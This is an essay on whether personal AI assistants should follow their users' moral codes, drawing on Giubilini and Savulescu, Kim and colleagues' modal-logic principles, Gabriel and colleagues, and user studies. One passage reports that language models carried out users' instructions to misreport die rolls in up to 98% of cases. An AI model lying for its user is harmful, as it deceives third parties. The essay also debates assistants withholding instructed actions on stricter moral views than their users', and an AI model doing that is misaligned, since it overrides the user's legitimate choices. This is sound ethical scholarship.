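4. An assistant should therefore act on its user's moral framework.

### Disagreement, delegation and the supplier's claim

Ana won't join a gym that sells its members' data, while Tom thinks a lower fee makes up for it. Both positions are legal, and Ana and Tom can each give reasons the other understands. The premise about disagreement fits such cases, but it doesn't cover everything the law allows. Many lies to friends are legal, and someone who sees nothing wrong with telling them isn't just taking one side in a reasonable debate.

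People often decide badly by their own standards, so the premise about delegation needs to be read more precisely. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe someone who cares about the environment but throws a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. They propose software that would collect the missing facts and work out what her principles require. On this reading, a delegate should decide as the user would if she had the facts, the time and the self-control.

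Delegation can also change what people want done. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report ten die rolls that only they could see and paid them more for higher numbers. They randomly assigned 597 participants to four ways of reporting. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. So were about 75% of those who gave a program a rule for each number, 50% of those who chose example data to train it, and 15% of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures.

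Someone who would not lie herself may therefore set a goal that leads software to lie for her. If Ana would never invent a rival offer, but her assistant invents one because she told it to get the lowest price, it isn't acting on her values. This is a reason to prefer explicit norms to general goals, although even when people gave explicit rules, they were less honest than when they reported for themselves.

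The supplier's claim to decide is weak. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out that developers often choose an assistant's principles in private, and that the people whose ratings shape its behaviour may be quite unlike its users. They expect the question "Who gave you the right to decide?" to keep coming up. But the same question applies to a user whose decision affects somebody else. A supplier also doesn't need better moral judgement than a customer to refuse a request, any more than a locksmith does when asked to open a neighbour's door.

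The premises are good reasons to let Ana's values govern her own affairs, but much weaker reasons to let those values govern decisions that mainly affect other people.

### From what people value to what they ought to do

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) raises the more basic objection that facts about what people value do not by themselves imply that anyone ought to do anything. If people discriminate, it doesn't follow that they should, but a system that learns from their behaviour will learn to discriminate too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. Choosing better teachers is difficult because many biases are unconscious, and studies have found them even in professional ethicists.

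The argument from delegation avoids this mistake, since "a delegate should decide as the user would" is already a moral claim, but that claim needs its own justification. Kim and colleagues accept that a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" would connect facts to duties, but they ask what justifies that premise.

They instead propose using ethical principles to determine which conditions an action must meet, and data about people, including their values, to check whether the action meets them. They formulate three such conditions in modal logic.

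Marco, an invented friend of Ana's, sincerely believes that a lie does no harm if nobody finds out. He has promised to help Ana move house on Saturday, but then someone offers him a football ticket. He tells his assistant to write to Ana's assistant that he has the flu.

Kim and colleagues represent a decision as an action plan, C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), which means that agent a takes the reasons C to justify the action A. (The arrow has a different meaning here than in defeasible deontic logic.) The generalisation principle requires that

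◇ₐ Poss[∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)].

Here ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that", Poss means "it is physically possible that", and ∀x means "for every agent x". In other words, agent a must be able to believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while a's own reasons still held and a still acted on them. In the paper's example, a man steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails.

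Marco's reasons for lying are that he wants to get out of a promise and that his friend will believe a false excuse. If everyone lied in those circumstances, friends would stop believing excuses, so his plan would fail too. Whether they would stop is a question of fact, which a survey could help to answer.

The result depends on how Marco describes his reasons. If his plan covered only football tickets offered in the week of a friend's move, everyone could adopt it and excuses would remain believable. Kim and colleagues rule out such a narrow plan by requiring it to use the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action, and football is presumably irrelevant to whether Marco thinks lying is acceptable. But to apply this requirement, his assistant would have to know which details matter to him.

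### Utility, autonomy and the designer's plan

Under the utility principle, the agent must be able to rationally believe that

u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), A′(a))

for every available action A′ that satisfies the other two principles. The function u measures the expected benefit, minus the harm, to everyone the action affects. Marco's plan fails if keeping his promise would help Ana more than missing the match would cost him. This principle has less to say against the lie itself, since a kind excuse might cause less distress than the truth.

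The autonomy principle concerns conflicts with other people's plans. Without informed consent, an agent must not adopt a plan that clashes with another person's ethical plan. If b's plan is to do B for reasons D, the two plans are compatible when

◇ₐ Poss[A(a) ∧ B(b)] ∨ ◇ₐ ¬Poss[C(a) ∧ D(b)].

An agent a does not violate another person's autonomy if a can believe either that both their actions could happen together or that the reasons for them could never both apply. Suppose a man starts to cross a street and a stranger pulls him out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed. The man planned to cross only if no car was coming, and the stranger acted because one was. Their reasons can't both apply, so the stranger has used force without violating the man's autonomy.

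This helps explain when Ana's assistant may withhold something she told it to send. If she agreed to send her pulse readings to a clinic on condition that the clinic deletes them, and the assistant learns that the clinic doesn't delete them, withholding them respects her plan. If her plan is ethical and the assistant withholds them only because it takes a stricter view of privacy than she does, it violates her autonomy.

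The principle is weaker against risks. In another of the paper's examples, a driver may brake for a pedestrian even though the car behind is very close, because it is still possible, however unlikely, that nobody will collide. By the same standard, an assistant could give Ana's address to someone who will probably, but not certainly, use it to harm her. The assistant would need the utility principle to rule this out.

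An assistant that applied all three principles would leave little room for its user's morality. The utility principle requires the action with the greatest total benefit among those that pass the other two tests, so Ana's own moral code could only settle ties. Many people reject such a demanding rule. Kim and colleagues do not defend their principles or claim that the list is complete, and a supplier that built all three into an assistant would impose a contested moral theory on its users. Generalisation and autonomy are more promising as limits, because they rule out some actions and leave the choice among the rest to the user.

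Kim and colleagues also treat the designer of a self-driving vehicle's software as the agent whose plan must pass. Their example is an ambulance that uses its siren on every trip to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would start ignoring sirens. Similarly, the designer of Marco's assistant might plan to have it send any false message that a user approves and a recipient will believe. If every designer did this, people would stop believing messages from assistants. This objection holds however Marco describes his own reasons, so designers have a reason to ban such lies that doesn't depend on correcting his morals.

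### When the agent only applies its user's code

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor offers a way around the gap between facts and duties. One can rewrite its advice "you ought to do x" as "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x". Like the formula "obligatory according to Ana", this is a statement about a moral code, and it can be true whether or not the code is good.

The reply works for an advisor, who could tell Marco that, by his own standards, he may claim to have the flu. This is a conditional statement about Marco's principles, and he would then decide whether to make the claim. But when his assistant sends the message, Ana receives a lie and changes her plans because of it.

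The action therefore needs a justification that the advice did not. When the action concerns only Marco, such as choosing his own gym, his right to run his own life justifies it, but that right doesn't extend to deciding what Ana will believe about Saturday. The right is also a moral premise, but it is much less controversial than the principle that machines should have their users' values in everything.

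Marco and the designer cannot shift the blame to the software either. Constantinescu, a philosopher at the University of Bucharest, argues that artificial moral advisors cannot be morally responsible agents and that using them to offload human responsibility is inadequate. An assistant may act as well as advise, but the ability to send messages does not obviously make it responsible for them.

A human delegate has his own conscience. Köbis and colleagues gave people's written instructions for the die-roll task to human agents and to four language models from 2023 and 2024. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though complying paid more. If all assistants only applied their users' codes, people like Marco would lose this check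 on their behaviour. Newer models may refuse more often, but a designer who wants them to refuse no longer wants an agent that only applies its user's code.

### Moral limits on serving a user

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes aligning an AI system with each user's preferences separately, which avoids merging incompatible preferences. But two users' plans can still conflict. Marco and Ana have made plans for the same Saturday, so their assistants need some limit on what each may do to the other's user.

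| Outer limit | Who sets it | What happens to Marco's false excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Legislators and courts | His assistant sends it |
| Shared moral principles | Experts chosen by the designers | It depends on whether their principles cover lies between friends |
| A balance between everyone's claims | A fair process of public deliberation | His assistant refuses if sending it would favour him disproportionately |

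The law binds everyone, and users can look it up. But it permits most everyday lies, perhaps because conscience and the fear of losing friends usually keep people from lying too much. An assistant has neither, and it can send a false excuse before Marco has time to feel bad about it.

Giubilini and Savulescu would add "moral filters" based on principles that liberal societies already enforce, such as mutual respect, tolerance and the protection of life. A group of moral experts would help to choose the filters. With these in place, the advisor would never recommend killing or stealing, even though stealing might be right to save someone from starvation. Giubilini and Savulescu accept such errors because these cases are rare and users can ignore the advice. The second reason doesn't apply to an agent that acts or refuses to act by itself.

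A filter against lying would make errors far more often. It would stop Marco's excuse, but also stop Ana's assistant from misleading a stalker about where she is. A filter with exceptions would need the same kind of priorities as Ana's rules. If professional ethicists are as prone to bias as Kim and colleagues report, a panel of experts can't guarantee that the filters will be right.

Gabriel and colleagues describe a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society, which includes people who don't use assistants. An assistant serves its user well when it benefits her on request and in the way she expects. It fails if it disproportionately favours the developer over the user or society, the user over society, or society over the user. It also fails if it manipulates people for its own goals, or harms someone without benefiting anyone. The developer's claims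 carry less moral weight than the other parties'. Strong privacy protections might make a product unprofitable by depriving its developer of valuable data, but that wouldn't make the product unethical.

On this account, assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". Some partiality is acceptable, so Marco's assistant may look for a polite way to get him out of the move. But people also have rights, and Gabriel and colleagues doubt that a designer should simply weigh one person's rights against another's advantage. Marco's promise gave Ana a claim to his help, and his lie would hide from her that he is breaking that promise, so the assistant has a good reason to refuse to send the lie.

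The account is less helpful with borderline cases, because it does not define "disproportionately". Gabriel and colleagues want societies to work this out through fair deliberation, for example with representative samples of the public. Until that happens, designers have to guess the result.

Marco's assistant can protect his privacy without deceiving Ana. It could write that he can't come on Saturday, leave out the reason, and ask whether he could help on Sunday. Ana may be annoyed, but she can find someone else to carry the boxes. A rule that bans false statements but permits omissions will often protect third parties with little disadvantage to the user.

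### Does delegation protect autonomy or weaken moral judgement?

Giubilini and Savulescu think an advisor working from its user's principles would increase her autonomy by helping her live by them more consistently. Its advice could also improve her principles. If it tells a utilitarian that her principles require her to give away half her income, she may decide to give more than before, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian.

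The assistant first has to notice that a moral question has come up, an ability that London, Razin and colleagues call moral discernment in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*. In their example, Ann, a woman in her seventies, has resisted her doctor's advice over several appointments to see a dietitian. When the doctor brings up sweets again, Ann says, "If you think it will help, what do I have to lose?" The doctor correctly takes this as agreement. An assistant that summarised the conversation without knowing its history could leave out the commitment she had just made.

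Ann has a similar problem with her schedule. She arranges breakfast with her daughter before an eye appointment, then learns that she has to fast for twelve hours beforehand. The two entries don't overlap in the calendar, but she can't do both. London and colleagues argue that relying on an assistant that misses such conflicts threatens a person's autonomy, because her decisions then leave out concerns that matter. This is true even if the assistant has a perfect record of her values. Ann could reduce the risk by checking everything herself, but she wanted help because she finds that work difficult.

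Another worry is that the user will get out of practice at making moral decisions. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at moral decisions through lack of experience, an idea he credits to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, connect it to the difference between being told that it is raining and being pointed to the window to see for oneself. Someone who is only told which action is right may do it without understanding why, and will be no better prepared for a new case when the advisor is unavailable.

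Landes and colleagues think that an advisor that uses its user's own values is particularly likely to make the user complacent. People tend to trust their own values, so they will trust a machine presented as applying them, and they may feel that their moral work ended when they set it up. Landes and colleagues prefer a Socratic advisor, which asks questions and leaves the conclusion to the user.

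That would be a poor model for most of what Ana's assistant does. If it answered every data request by asking her what privacy means to her, she might as well handle the requests herself. Landes and colleagues are also looking for ways to make people morally better, whereas Ana mainly wants her existing decisions carried out. Their criticism applies more directly when a request raises a question she has never considered, because the assistant's prediction of her answer could replace the thinking she would have done to reach one.

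Researchers disagree about whether deskilling will happen. A project at the Australian National University sets out the argument that moral judgement is a practical skill, which people lose or never acquire without experience. But people may also be able to develop good moral judgement by purely intellectual means. The project description says that the technology is too new and powerful for people to wait for a long-term study of its effects.

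There is better evidence about what people already hand over to assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for cases where people might form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the assistant, or let it take over actions that should express their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users sent messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

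In separate feedback data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe signs of these problems more positively than average, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an assistant supports its user's autonomy. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards, and it did not test whether anyone's moral judgement got worse.

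Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of power when people need that skill to see the world accurately, recognise what they value or act on it. A sailor with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars has not lost power, because he can still go where he wants. By this standard, Ana can safely forget how to read privacy policies, but not how to tell whether a disclosure would betray a friend.

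An assistant that only gives advice would still influence its user. In a dissertation, Wolff found that AI recommendations affected people's choices in nine moral dilemmas about as much as human recommendations did. Advice to follow a moral rule changed choices more than advice to produce the best overall result.

Delegation is most likely to protect Ana's autonomy when she has already thought about a question and the assistant is repeating her answer. In new kinds of cases, and occasionally in familiar ones, the assistant could give her the facts and let her decide before it shows her its prediction. She would get some practice at deciding, and any difference between her answer and the prediction would show that either the assistant's model of her or her own view should be reconsidered.

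### What relativists and realists would want

A personal assistant can follow its user's moral code without presupposing moral relativism, the view that moral judgements are true only relative to a culture, a group or, in some versions, a person. The argument from delegation concerns who should decide, and someone can be entitled to make a decision and still get it wrong. A doctor, for example, may respect a patient's refusal of treatment while believing that the refusal is a mistake.

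Giubilini and Savulescu consider relativism indefensible. They start with the user's code because they want to respect her autonomy and hope that seeing the consequences of her principles will lead her to better ones. They also point out that relativists don't have to regard all moral codes as equally good or equally worthy of respect. A society can have practical and political reasons to restrain Marco whether or not there is an objective truth about lying.

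Relativists would want different things from the assistant depending on what they think morality is relative to. If morality is relative to each person's deepest commitments, the assistant mainly needs an accurate account of Ana's. If it is relative to a community's standards, Ana's own code could be mistaken. The assistant would then also need to know what her community expects, and how to decide which community counts when she deals with someone from another one.

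Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, would see Ana's code as her best attempt so far to find the moral truth. They would want the assistant to point out inconsistencies, describe the effects on other people and present good arguments against her view. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that an assistant might even try to persuade its user. That is risky when the software's supplier has interests of its own, and a supplier's confidence in its moral views isn't evidence that they are true. Realism therefore doesn't settle who should control the assistant.

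The relativist and realist views differ most when Ana changes her mind. If she drops her rule against sending health data to insurers, a relativist who ties morality to personal commitments would want the assistant to find out whether she has really given up the value behind the rule. A realist would also want it to ask whether she was right to give up that value.
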